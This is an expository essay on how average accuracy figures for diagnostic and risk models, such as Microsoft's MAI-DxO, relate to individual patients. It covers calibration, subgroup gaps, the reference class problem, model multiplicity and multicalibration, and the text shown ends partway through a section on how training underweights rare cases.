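# Average accuracy and the individual case in AI-assisted decisions

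## What an average accuracy figure says about one person

Many doctors, judges and caseworkers now make decisions using the output of a statistical model, such as a probable diagnosis, a risk score, or a flag on a scan or benefits claim. The usual argument for relying on such a model is that its aggregate accuracy, the share of cases it gets right across a whole test population, is higher than people's. But each decision concerns one person, so the professional has to make a judgement about that person from a figure for the population. Whether that inference is sound depends on what else the professional knows about the person and the test.

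### The MAI-DxO comparison

In June 2025 Microsoft claimed that its diagnostic system had solved up to 85% of a set of difficult published cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians (King and Nori, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, 2025). The system, called the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator or MAI-DxO, prompts one language model to write in the roles of five doctors. One role keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another picks tests, and the other three look for contrary evidence, watch the cost and check the output for errors. After each round the system asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

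In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) based the test behind the claim on 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The cases come from a long-running series of edited transcripts of conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) describes them as diagnostic puzzles that generally end in a diagnosis confirmed by pathology. The journal selects them because they are hard and instructive.

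The researchers turned each case into an exercise that began with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or the program had to request any further information from a second language model, the "gatekeeper", which held the full file. If they requested a test that was missing from the file, the gatekeeper made up a plausible result. A third model graded the final diagnosis on a five-point scale. A grade of four or five counted as correct, because at that level the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

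The 21 physicians, from the United States and Britain, had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They worked by text chat on only the 56 most recent cases. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or any other outside source, because the cases and their answers are online. King and Nori acknowledge that the physicians also had no colleagues or textbooks to consult. In practice, a family doctor with such a patient would look things up, ask someone, and quite probably refer the patient to a specialist. The physicians averaged 19.9% accuracy, and the best reached 41%. MAI-DxO's most accurate configuration scored 85.5% on all 304 cases. AI systems tended to do somewhat better on the 56 cases the physicians saw, so the difference in case sets did not favor the program.

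A newer version appeared in *Science* in October 2026. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) gives the scores as 83.2% for MAI-DxO and 36.1% for generalists who could consult reference materials. MAI-DxO's lead fell from about 66 points to 47, mostly because the doctors scored higher. The comparison again left out specialists and medical teams, who usually handle cases like these, as UA.News noted in *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*.

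The *Science* version also added 325 emergency department records, on which the program scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. This sample was also selective. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, it includes only patients who were later admitted to the hospital and had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and it excludes direct admissions to intensive care. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the records corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, which suggests that the answer key contains errors.

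In a separate study, also published in *Science*, in April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI model the real records of emergency patients and compared it with two experienced physicians (KIOS, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors*, 2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model had the correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases and the physicians in 55%, a 12-point lead for the model.

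These studies measured leads of AI over doctors ranging from 12 to 66 points, but they used different models, doctors and scoring rules, so the numbers do not form a trend. These differences do not make the claim of AI superiority false. MAI-DxO beat working generalists on hard published cases presented in writing, and better conditions for the doctors would probably narrow that lead but might well not close it. The spread does show that each lead is specific to a set of cases and conditions, so a doctor who wants to apply it to her patient has to ask how that patient relates to the cases studied.

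### What the performance measures measure

Accuracy is one of several figures that developers report. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) gives an example that introduces most of them. Among 1,000 women without symptoms who come for a routine mammogram, about 10 (1%) have breast cancer.

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. If it is 90%, the test flags 9 of the 10 women with cancer. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears. Berz's example has a false-positive rate of 9%, so specificity is 91%, and the test clears about 901 of the 990 healthy women. *Accuracy* is the share of all results that are correct, here about 910 of 1,000, or 91%. High accuracy can be very misleading. A "test" that cleared every woman without examining her would be 99% accurate but would find no cancers.

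A woman with a positive result wants to know how likely she is to have cancer. The test has flagged 9 women with the disease and about 89 without it, so her chance is 9 in 98, or roughly 9%. Berz observes that doctors often put it near 90% because they mistake the test's sensitivity for this probability. In a group where 10% of women had cancer, the same test would flag 90 women with the disease and 81 without it, and a positive result would mean a 53% chance of cancer because the disease is more common in that group.

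The *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, or AUROC, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. Suppose two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The sick patient has the higher score in five of the six possible sick-healthy pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, halving all five would leave it at 0.83, although the scores would be different as probabilities.

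AUROC does not measure *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model assigns a risk of 20% to 200 patients, about 40 of them have the condition. Each patient gets her own number, but it may not match her risk. The 200 might consist of 100 people of whom 5 have the condition and another 100 of whom 35 do. The model would still be calibrated at 20%, but that figure would be too high for the first group and too low for the second. A model that assigned 1% to every woman in the mammogram example would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish between any two of them.

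All of these are properties of a set of cases. Sensitivity cannot be calculated for a single woman, who either has cancer or does not and whose result is either right or wrong. Nor can a figure be calculated for a set that lacks the right people. The journal cases behind MAI-DxO's 85.5% included no healthy patients and none with benign complaints, and Nori and colleagues state that they therefore could not measure false positives. The 85.5% measures how often the program finds the disease in patients ill enough, and puzzling enough, for a journal article. The test could not measure how often the program would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a tension headache.

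### A thousand patients

An average can hide information even when every figure in it is correct. In a made-up example, a model and a doctor each diagnose the same 1,000 patients, of whom 900 are typical and 100 are atypical.

| | Typical (900) | Atypical (100) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 846 (94%) | 60 (60%) | 906 (90.6%) |
| Doctor right | 774 (86%) | 80 (80%) | 854 (85.4%) |
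| Model's lead, in points | +8 | −20 | +5.2 |
| Model for typical, doctor for atypical | 846 | 80 | 926 (92.6%) |

The model is 5.2 percentage points more accurate than the doctor overall but 20 points less accurate on the atypical patients. The overall lead is an average of the differences in the two groups, weighted by group size (0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 20 = 5.2). Typical patients are nine times as numerous, so an 8-point gain among them outweighs a 20-point loss among the rest. The lead also depends on the mix of patients. If 286 of the 1,000 patients were atypical, and the model and the doctor performed exactly as before within each group, they would tie at about 843 correct diagnoses each.

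Using the model for the typical patients and the doctor for the atypical ones gives 926 correct diagnoses, 20 more than the model alone and 72 more than the doctor alone. This assumes that someone can tell beforehand which patients are atypical. A doctor who overrides the model for the wrong patients loses some or all of the gain.

The totals alone don't show whether any patient would be better off with the doctor's answer. The model diagnoses 906 patients correctly and misdiagnoses 94, while the doctor diagnoses 854 correctly and misdiagnoses 146. If the doctor also misdiagnoses all 94 of the patients the model gets wrong, no patient would be better off with the doctor's answer. If the two groups don't overlap at all, the doctor would be right about all 94. The totals are consistent with both cases and everything in between. The results by patient type rule out the first case. Among the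 atypical patients, the model misdiagnoses 40 and the doctor only 20, so the doctor must be right about at least 20 patients whom the model gets wrong.

*Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* (2022) illustrates the point with a question that the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton asked on Twitter in 2020: should an AI surgeon that nobody can explain be illegal if it cures 90% of its cancer patients and a human surgeon cures 80%? Hinton evidently thought the answer was obvious. The researcher Kate Crawford replied by asking about the other 10%. What if the AI had been trained mostly on data from white men, and its failures fell on women and Black patients?

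According to the essay, whether a particular patient should choose the AI depends on what causes the failures. If only severity matters, and the AI can handle more severe tumours than the human can, then the AI fails only where the human would also fail, and everyone should choose the AI. But if the AI fails on tumours unlike those in its training data, while the human does well on large tumours and badly on small ones, a patient with a large tumour in an odd position may do better with the human. Sorting patients by tumour would then very likely give better results than using either surgeon alone. The human's 80% is also an average across many surgical teams, some of which may exceed 90%.

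### The step from average to case

Someone who follows the model because of its average is reasoning roughly like this:

1. In this population the model is right for 90.6% of patients and the doctor for 85.4%.
2. This patient belongs to the population.
3. The person deciding knows nothing further that bears on this case.
4. So the model is more likely than the doctor to be right about this patient.

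Logicians call an argument of this form a *statistical syllogism*. It moves from a frequency in a group to a probability for one member, and it is a legitimate way to reason. Unlike with a deductive argument, new information can overturn its conclusion. If the doctor learns that the patient is atypical, lines 1 and 2 remain true, but line 3 becomes false. The relevant figures are now 60% and 80%, and the doctor is the better guide.

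The argument depends mostly on the condition in line 3, which is stricter than it looks. In practice, someone has to choose between the model and the doctor only when they disagree, and their disagreement is itself a further fact about the case. Suppose that their failures never overlap. They then disagree about 240 of the 1,000 patients, and the model is right for 146 of these, or 61%. The model must still be favoured because, whatever the overlap, the patients whom only the model gets right outnumber those whom only the doctor gets right by 52. But in this case a doctor who thinks "the model is right nine times in ten, so it is probably right here and I am wrong" is far too confident in the model.

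The 85.4% might be an average across many doctors, and Berz points out that a model can outperform the average doctor without outperforming a particular one. This distinction doesn't help the generalists in the first MAI-DxO test, the best of whom scored less than half of what the program did. It could matter more in a study of over 40,000 diagnoses that Berz cites, where groups of AI models were more accurate than 85% of the doctors but did not beat the rest, about one in seven. A doctor would need some record of her own results to know whether she is one of those the models did not beat.

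Berz goes further, writing that mathematical probability offers "little assistance in determining the odds of individual cases". This seems too strong as a general claim. A doctor who knows nothing further and ignores a lead of 5.2 points will on average misdiagnose 52 more patients in every thousand, and each of them is an individual case. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* likewise holds that the patient should choose the AI surgeon if the overall cure rates are the only information anyone has. Berz argues more convincingly that clinicians can seldom tell whether a model's data represent their own patients. That is a reason to doubt that the argument's condition is met, but it doesn't make the argument invalid.

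A doctor may see that a patient is unusual when nobody has measured how the model performs on such patients. The essay cautions against assuming that it does worse. If the training data includes few such patients, that is a reason to suspect a higher failure rate, but only a study of outcomes can establish one. Until then, the doctor doesn't know whether the model is more or less accurate for such patients than on average, or by how much. The average is therefore a weaker reason to rely on the model, but no better reason outweighs it yet.

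The statistical syllogism is related to the *fallacy of division*, which assumes that what is true of a group is true of each member. A committee with an average age of 50 may not have a single 50-year-old on it. Similarly, the model is 5.2 points more accurate than the doctor across the thousand patients, but it is 8 points more accurate for the typical patients and 20 points less accurate for the atypical ones. Someone who commits the fallacy concludes from the average that the model is the better guide for every patient, including this one.

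The syllogism and the fallacy are easy to confuse because in most cases both lead to the same advice, which is to follow the model. If the doctor learns that the patient is atypical, someone reasoning by the syllogism will change the advice, but someone committing the fallacy will see no reason to, because they assumed from the start that the model was better for everybody.

The condition can fail in three ways. In the reference class problem, the patient belongs to several groups with different frequencies, so the probability depends on the comparison group. In a subgroup gap, the model performs worse for one part of the population than for another, as it does for the atypical patients here. In distribution shift, the patient comes from a hospital, period or population unlike the one in which the developers tested the model. In each case the professional has to decide whether to defer, which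 means acting on the model's output on the grounds that it is more reliable than her own judgement. If she defers without checking and the patient comes to harm, somebody will have to decide whether she is to blame.

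## Which group a person is compared with, and why equally accurate models disagree

A doctor tells a patient that she has a 10% chance of having a stroke in the next five years. The figure comes from a group of people like her, about one in ten of whom had a stroke within five years. But "people like her" could mean women of her age, people with diabetes or smokers, and strokes are more common in some of these groups than in others. A *reference class* is the group whose observed frequency serves as the probability for one case. The *reference class problem* is that the data do not show which of the patient's groups to use.

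The logician John Venn described the reference class problem in 1866, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave it its standard form in 1949. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that every interpretation of probability runs into the problem, not only the view of probability as a frequency, which Venn and Reichenbach held. In 2020 the philosopher Jonathan Fuller suggested that doctors should instead treat a patient's 10% as a *credence*, or degree of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, applies Hájek's argument to Fuller's suggestion. If credences only have to be consistent with one another, a person may be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, as long as she is 1% sure that it won't, and credences like that are no use to a patient. If they also have to fit the evidence, the doctor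 still has to choose among the frequencies for different groups.

Knowing more about the patient does not always help. A doctor may know what each of two drugs does alone, but in a patient who takes both, the effects could add up, cancel out or cause harm. Devanesan thinks the doctor cannot rationally arrive at a number without evidence on the combination. He doesn't conclude that all estimates for individuals are irrational, since people make decent judgements from mixed evidence every day.

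### Alfred at the rodeo

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem with a case that the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger adapted from L. Jonathan Cohen. At a rodeo, 99% of the people got in without paying, and someone wants to know how likely it is that Alfred did not pay. The rate was 10% among the former boy scouts there and 33% among the Canadians. Alfred is the only person at the rodeo who is both a former boy scout and a Canadian.

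So the probability that Alfred failed to pay is 99%, 10% or 33%. The statistical syllogism gives a different conclusion for each group, even though each frequency is correct. The figure for the whole crowd is the easiest to discard, because the scouts and the Canadians are more specific groups. But neither of these contains the other, so neither is more specific. The only group more specific than both is "Canadian former boy scouts". Alfred is its only member, so its frequency depends on whether he paid, which is the original question.

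Some choices of group are clearly worse than others. Roth and Tolbert retell a story from the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman at the club handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Most of the attendants were Black and few of the members were, so his race gave her some statistical basis for assuming he was an attendant. But every attendant wore a uniform, and she ignored the fact that Franklin visibly wasn't wearing one, though clothing was a far better guide than race. In Alfred's case, nobody has a fact that shows as clearly which group to use.

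### The narrowest group runs out of data

Reichenbach's rule was to take the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Preferring a narrower class is sensible because it uses more of what the doctor knows. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, cites formal results showing that the narrowest class gives the most accurate predictions. One of the two difficulties he describes, which also arises in Alfred's case, is that classes can't all be ranked from broad to narrow. Men who weigh more than 80 kilograms and men with dark hair are both narrower classes than men, but neither is narrower than the other.

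Narrowing a class also leaves fewer records to estimate from. Suppose a hospital has records of 100,000 patients, and each further yes-or-no fact about a new patient halves the number of records that match hers. Ten facts leave about 98 records. If 20% of those patients had a stroke, sampling error alone makes that figure uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. After seventeen facts, there is probably no matching record left. Under the rule, the doctor should stop somewhere before this, while the statistics are still "reliable", but the rule doesn't specify where.

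An American drug case shows both difficulties. Customs officers caught Charles Shonubi at New York's JFK airport in December 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. Evidence at his trial showed at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and the sentencing guidelines required an estimate of the total amount carried on all eight. As Buchholz recounts, the first estimate multiplied 427.7 grams by eight, which treats Shonubi as a class of one. An appeals court threw out the resulting sentence for lack of "specific evidence". The next estimate used the amounts found on 117 Nigerian smugglers at JFK between his first and last known trips. Legal scholars then asked why the class should not be all smugglers at JFK, or Nigerian smugglers at any airport. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, and comparing him with other toll collectors there would have given a very different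 estimate.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed a different place to stop narrowing the class. A class is *homogeneous* if dividing it further would not change the frequency of the outcome, and Salmon recommended using the broadest such class. But to confirm that a class is homogeneous, a researcher would have to check every possible way of dividing it, and Roth and Tolbert point out that no finite dataset allows this.

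In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid examines inference from groups to individuals and from individuals to groups. He concludes that going from groups to individuals can't be done "in an entirely satisfactory way". *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) restates his reason in the notation of machine learning. We want the probability for one person, but the data only give averages over groups that contain that person. When these averages differ, they don't show which one is the right substitute.

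Dawid then works in the opposite direction, assuming that each person has a risk and asking what this implies about frequencies in groups. This gives essentially unique values, but they are relative to a stated body of information, and usually nobody can compute them. A woman's risk may therefore be a definite number given her age, blood pressure and smoking history, but not without specifying such information. Dawid still thinks individual risk has practical value if people remember its pitfalls. For a doctor, this means that a model's 10% is always 10% given the model's inputs, and different inputs could properly give another figure for the same woman.

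### Reliable at what?

A doctor who defers to a model instead of estimating the patient's probability herself still faces this problem, because the model's reliability is also a frequency. It is the share of cases in which the model is right, and somebody has to choose which cases to count.

Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. It is an objection to *process reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. In the main example in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998), Smith looks out of her window, sees a maple and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. The chain of events from tree to belief happens only once, so it has no success rate. Only a *type* of process has one, and this chain belongs to many types. One is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable.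 Another is recognizing a maple by its leaves, which is more reliable. Because the window glass is solid, the chain also belongs to the type "identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction", which is usually unreliable.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It has to choose the type by a general principle, because otherwise people will choose whichever type gives the verdict they already favour. Its verdicts about justification have to be believable. And it can't indirectly bring in some other standard, for instance by making "belief based on good evidence" one of the types. They argue that no proposal meets all three and that the prospects are "worse than bleak". For example, everyday categories are too broad. "Identifying an animal's species by sight" covers both giraffes, which are hard to mistake, and crocodiles, which most people confuse with alligators. Conee and Feldman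 note that the truth of a probability judgement depends on a reference class in much the same way.

The mammogram example in the previous section is a simple case of this problem. If a woman with a positive result hears that the test is 91% accurate, that figure is true across all results, but she needs the figure for positive results, only 9% of which are correct.

In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman (2023) asks what range of inputs we should use to judge the reliability of an AI system whose outputs people believe. He rejects the widest range, all possible inputs, because almost every system would then count as unreliable. Most possible images are meaningless noise, and even realistic ones can cause errors. In an experiment he cites, a vision model recognized vehicles in ordinary positions but misclassified 97% of the possible poses, and mistook an overturned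 school bus for a snowplough. A model like this can still be reliable on a motorway, where buses are usually upright.

Buijsman therefore proposes to measure reliability over cases that resemble the actual one in two ways. The inputs should be similar, so that a program's success on white men's faces doesn't count in favour of its output for a Black woman. The contents should also be similar, so if the output is "cancer", the relevant cases are those in which the program reports cancer or should have. In the mammogram example, these are the 98 women with positive results and the one whose cancer the test missed. The test is right about 9 of these 99 women, so its reliability by Buijsman's measure is about 9%, which is a much better guide for the woman with the positive result.

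The range must not be too narrow either. Someone who multiplies by adding will get 2 × 2 right, and if the range contained only that problem, the method would count as perfectly reliable. Buijsman asks for ranges that are "reasonably large, but not too large" and suggests a mathematical distance between inputs as one way to define similarity. One such measure takes the difference between two people on each recorded feature, scales it by how much that feature usually varies, and adds up the results. But someone still has to choose the features, and Alfred is close to the other scouts if the measure includes scouting and close to the other Canadians if it includes nationality. Buijsman's proposal excludes some badly chosen ranges, including the one behind the 91%, but doesn't provide a way to choose between two sensible ranges that give different figures.

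Using a statistical rule to choose the type automatically doesn't seem to work either. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013) proves that one such rule either fails to pick out a single type or picks one so narrow that "reliable" means only "true in this case". The second outcome resembles Reichenbach's narrowest class when it contains only one person.

### Do deep networks escape the problem?

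Buchholz argues that some machine-learning models handle the trade-off between narrow classes and reliable predictions better than older statistical methods do. In older statistics, a model that uses many facts about each person works with a narrow class, but if it has few cases to learn from, it tends to *overfit*, meaning it memorizes those cases and predicts new ones badly. Statisticians avoid this by dropping variables, but they may lose some that matter.

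By contrast, large enough neural networks can fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. One explanation is that the usual training method favours simple solutions by keeping most of the network's internal weights small, so that irrelevant features have little influence on the output. If so, Buchholz argues, the network begins with the narrowest class that the data can describe and ends up using exactly the features that help prediction. It would then have arrived at something close to Salmon's homogeneous class without anyone choosing it. Buchholz's main example is image recognition, where a picture may have more pixels than the dataset has pictures.

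He limits the claim to some networks and tasks. Training has to reach the best possible fit, and small changes to the input must not easily cause the network to make errors. He accepts that in many settings deep networks do no better than older methods.

Roth and Tolbert disagree with him in a footnote. They argue that if training found the right class, equally accurate networks should give the same person the same answer, but in practice they often don't. Computer scientists use the term *model multiplicity* for this disagreement between models that perform equally well on average. Each model has in effect sorted people into its own groups of similar cases, and average accuracy doesn't show which sorting is right.

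This is a good objection to the idea that a network discovers a single correct reference class, but a weaker one against what Buchholz says about images. Two image classifiers that are each right 99% of the time can disagree on at most 2% of pictures, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. In such tasks the picture usually contains enough information to determine the answer. A medical record from today does not determine whether a patient will have a stroke within five years, and two models with the same average performance can give her very different risks. Most decisions that doctors, judges and caseworkers make are like the stroke example.

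### Using a disagreement to improve the models

Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic in their argument than in their footnote. They accept that the reference class problem has no solution for one person. But they argue that an institution making predictions about many people never has to choose blindly between two well-supported models that often disagree, because it can look for errors where they differ.

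They call a model that outputs probabilities *consistent* on a reference class if its average prediction for the class matches the observed frequency to within a small tolerance. If a model predicts an average risk of 30% for smokers but 20% of them have the outcome, it is off by 10 points and is not consistent on smokers. A model is *multicalibrated* if it is consistent on every class in a chosen list. The classes may overlap, and some may depend on the model's own output, such as "everyone to whom the model assigns 20%".

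In Alfred's case, no single group frequency could match all three groups. A model is less constrained, because it can give members of the same group different predictions and only the averages have to match. In 2018 Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that a multicalibrated model exists for any list of classes and that a program can find one with a reasonable amount of data. The program finds a class on which the model fails, shifts the predictions for that class by the size of the error, and repeats. Every shift makes the model more accurate, so the process has to end.

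Multicalibrated models can still disagree. In a made-up example, a hospital has 1,000 patients in each of four groups and two models that predict whether a patient will be readmitted.

| | Men who smoke | Men who don't | Women who smoke | Women who don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's prediction | 50% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Model B's prediction | 30% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Actually readmitted | 40% | 30% | 30% | 20% |

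Both models are exactly right on average about men (35%), women (25%), smokers (35%) and non-smokers (25%), so they are consistent on all four classes. They are also equally accurate, since each is 10 points off for every patient, but their predictions differ by 20 points for every patient. If the hospital sends a nurse to visit every patient with a predicted risk of 35% or more, under model A she visits the men who smoke, and under model B she visits the men who don't smoke and the women who do, so no patient gets a visit under both models.

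To reconcile the models, the hospital splits its patients by which model gives them the higher risk. Model A gives the higher risk to men who smoke and women who don't smoke. For these 2,000 patients, A's average prediction is 40% and B's is 20%, but 30% were readmitted. The hospital therefore lowers A's predictions for them by 10 points and raises B's by 10 points. It makes the opposite corrections for the other 2,000 patients. Both models then match the bottom row of the table, so they agree about every patient.

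With only two features, a statistician would have looked at the four groups from the start, but she could not check every combination of hundreds of features. She can use the disagreement between the models to find a combination worth checking.

The general argument has the same steps. Suppose two models' predictions differ by more than some tolerance, say 5 points, for more than 5% of people. Model A gives the higher figure for some of these people, and model B gives the higher figure for the rest. The two groups have to be averaged separately, because otherwise the differences could cancel out, as they do for men and women in the table. At least one of the groups contains 2.5% of the population or more. In that group the models' average predictions are more than 5 points apart, so the observed frequency can't be within 2.5 points of both. At least one model therefore fails the consistency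 test, and the institution can correct it.

Each correction reduces that model's *Brier score*, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, where an outcome counts as 1 or 0. In the hospital example, both scores fall from 0.215 to 0.205. Each correction lowers the score by at least a minimum amount, and the score cannot go below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop. When they do, the models differ by more than 5 points for at most 5% of people. Roth and Tolbert estimate that this takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 cases with known outcomes, for models that start with a Brier score of 0.1 or less. They leave out constant factors, so the true numbers could be several times larger. The data needed does not grow with the number of features recorded about each person.

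This is a strong result for a hospital or an insurer because it removes the worry that the institution might have to pick arbitrarily between two equally good models that would treat a large part of the population differently. A hospital with two such models also has a better option than choosing the one with the slightly higher score.

The procedure does much less for one patient. In a population of 100,000, the models could still give as many as 5,000 people risks more than 5 percentage points apart after it finishes, and that group may be too small to tell from the data which model is wrong. Agreement between the models also doesn't make a prediction right for the patient. If she is one of the people in the table whose risk is now 30% under both models, but an illness missing from the records makes the risk 60% for people like her, both models are badly wrong. The procedure measures frequencies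 in large groups, so it can't check a prediction for a group with only one member, such as Alfred's.

### One patient, 59,400 models

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much a single patient's estimated risk can depend on the model builders' choices. In their example, a model estimates the probability that a suspicious ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps determine whether the patient should go to a specialist cancer surgeon.

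The team started from a model they considered good. It uses *logistic regression*, a standard statistical method for turning several measurements into a probability. Its six inputs are the patient's age, the size of the tumour, the proportion of solid tissue in it, the level of a blood protein called CA125, whether both ovaries have tumours, and whether the ultrasound shows blood flow in certain growths inside the tumour.

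They then varied how the model was built. They used 33 modelling options, including two other kinds of algorithm and different ways of handling continuous measurements such as age. Six data options combined two ways of measuring the tumour with three ways of handling missing blood results. The training patients came from one of 3 hospitals, in Leuven, Rome or Malmö. This gave 33 × 6 × 3 = 594 scenarios. The team trained a model for each scenario on each of 100 random samples of patients, which produced 59,400 models. They did this three times, with samples of 400, 2,000 and 10,000 patients.

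Every model then estimated the risk for the same 100 real patients from Leuven, none of whom were in the training data. The hospitals had only about 1,000 training patients each, so the team generated synthetic patients with similar characteristics for the larger samples. They repeated the exercise with 400 real patients per sample and got almost the same spread.

| | 400 training patients | 10,000 training patients |
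|---|---|---|
| **One scenario, different samples** | | |
| Average AUROC | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Average range of one patient's risk | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Models that would change the decision | 6% | 1% |
| **All 594 scenarios** | | |
| Average AUROC | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Average range of one patient's risk | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Models that would change the decision | 12% | 11% |

The range is the width of the middle 95% of the estimates for one patient, averaged over the 100 patients. A range of 0.39 means a typical patient might get a 10% risk from one model and 49% from another. For one patient, the estimates covered nearly the whole scale from 0 to 1. The last row in each half is calculated for a doctor who recommends surgery at a risk of 10% or more. For the average patient, 11% of the models trained on 10,000 people would lead that doctor to the opposite recommendation from the majority.

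The upper half of the table shows the uncertainty that researchers usually report, which comes from having a limited sample. More data almost eliminates it. The lower half adds the effects of the modelling choices, the measurements and the hospital, and using 25 times as many patients did little to reduce this combined uncertainty. A hospital that looked only at the usual margin of error would greatly underestimate how much the patient's estimate could have varied.

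The figure of 0.39 includes disagreement between models that were not equally good. AUROC averaged 0.92 to 0.93, but with 10,000 training patients individual models ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and some had no clinical value at the 10% threshold. Some of the options are also hard to defend. One splits each continuous measurement, such as age, into "high" and "low". Another fills in a missing blood result using the patient's final diagnosis, which a doctor with a new patient does not have. The three hospitals also had very different patients. About 23% of the tumours in Malmö were malignant, compared with about half in Rome.

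A narrower comparison in the supplement varies only the 33 modelling options and keeps the hospital and the measurements fixed, so it is closer to model multiplicity in the strict sense. With 10,000 training patients, the average range was 0.18, and 5% of models would have changed the decision. That range is less than half the headline figure, but a difference of 18 percentage points is still large for a patient deciding about surgery. Barreñada and colleagues think their study probably understates the full uncertainty, partly because every model used the same six inputs. This is a good reason, because adding or removing an input changes the reference class itself.

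The results don't contradict Roth and Tolbert, because nobody had reconciled these models. The reconciliation procedure would bring many of them closer together, but it needs tens of thousands of patients with known outcomes from the population in question. The Leuven dataset took about sixteen years to collect and contains 1,122 patients, about a thirtieth of the 34,000 in Roth and Tolbert's illustration. That much data may well exist for a common event such as hospital readmission, but it does not exist for an uncommon tumour at one hospital. Barreñada and colleagues hold that a model can still be worth using if it benefits patients as a whole.

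### Confidence intervals for one person

Forensic psychologists had an earlier version of this argument, about scores that predict whether an offender will be violent again. A typical score places an offender in a group, and the report to the court gives the share of that group who reoffended. In 2007 Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued that the margin of error for this share must be much wider when it is applied to one man than when it describes the group. They calculated the individual margin by setting the sample size to one in a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion. The intervals were so wide that the researchers considered the scores almost meaningless for individuals.

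Suppose 35 of 100 offenders in a group were violent again. The formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 45% for the group. With a sample size of one, it gives about 3% to 91%. Karl Hanson and Philip Howard replied in 2010 that a court can learn nothing from individual intervals about how accurate an instrument is, and the arithmetic supports them. For any group risk between 5% and 95%, the one-person interval is more than 80 points wide. It would be just as wide for a score that separated violent from non-violent offenders almost perfectly, because the formula doesn't include any measure of the score's quality.

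*A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) defines the risk of a group as the average of its members' individual risks and distinguishes this average from the estimate that researchers get from a sample. A group risk of 35% could mean that every member has a risk of 35%, or that 35 in every 100 are certain to reoffend and the other 65 certain not to. The ordinary confidence interval is for the average, and studying more offenders narrows it without showing which is true. So Hart, Michie and Cooke were right that the group's margin of error puts no limits on one man's risk. But setting the sample size in the formula to one doesn't measure how individual risks vary within the group, and it can't produce an interval for an individual's risk.

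Barreñada and colleagues avoided this mistake by calculating many estimates for the same patient and reporting their range. The range measures how much her estimate depends on decisions that have nothing to do with her, and unlike the one-person interval, it differs between patients. It isn't a confidence interval for her true risk either, since all the models could be wrong. With 10,000 training patients, the range was 0.06 for the patient whose estimates varied least and 0.98 for the one whose estimates varied most. A doctor would have good reason to treat these two patients' results differently, but a hospital normally has one model, which gives each patient a single estimate, and the two estimates could be the same.

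## When a model is accurate overall and worse for some groups

In the example of a thousand patients, the model did much worse on the atypical patients than on the typical ones, which is a subgroup gap. High overall accuracy can hide an even larger gap if the group is small. If a model is wrong about every patient in a group that makes up 2% of the total, and right about everyone else, it is still 98% accurate.

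Gaps in accuracy between groups have several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another. A doctor also can't tell from the gap alone whether to stop relying on the model for patients in the group where it is less accurate, because that depends on how well she would do without it.

### How rare cases lose weight in training

*The Average Patient Fallacy* (Azhir, Murphy and Estiri, 2025) describes a healthy 23-year-old woman who took the antibiotic Bactrim for acne and developed a life-threatening form of lung failure. Her doctors suspected a very rare reaction to the drug. The hospital's early-warning system never raised an alert. It had learned mostly from lung failure caused by sepsis, pneumonia and injury, and it relied on signs such as positive cultures, which she didn't have.

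Azhir and colleagues blame the standard way of training a model, which is to minimize its average error over all the training cases. Every case counts equally, so patients who make up 1% of the cases get only 1% of the weight in the average. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease by checking whether a blood marker is above a cut-off. The training data contain 950 patients of a common type and 50 of a rare type, in whom the disease raises the marker less.

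| | Errors, common type (950) | Errors, rare type (50) | All errors | Total if each rare patient counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cut-off | 40 | 20 | 60 | 240 |
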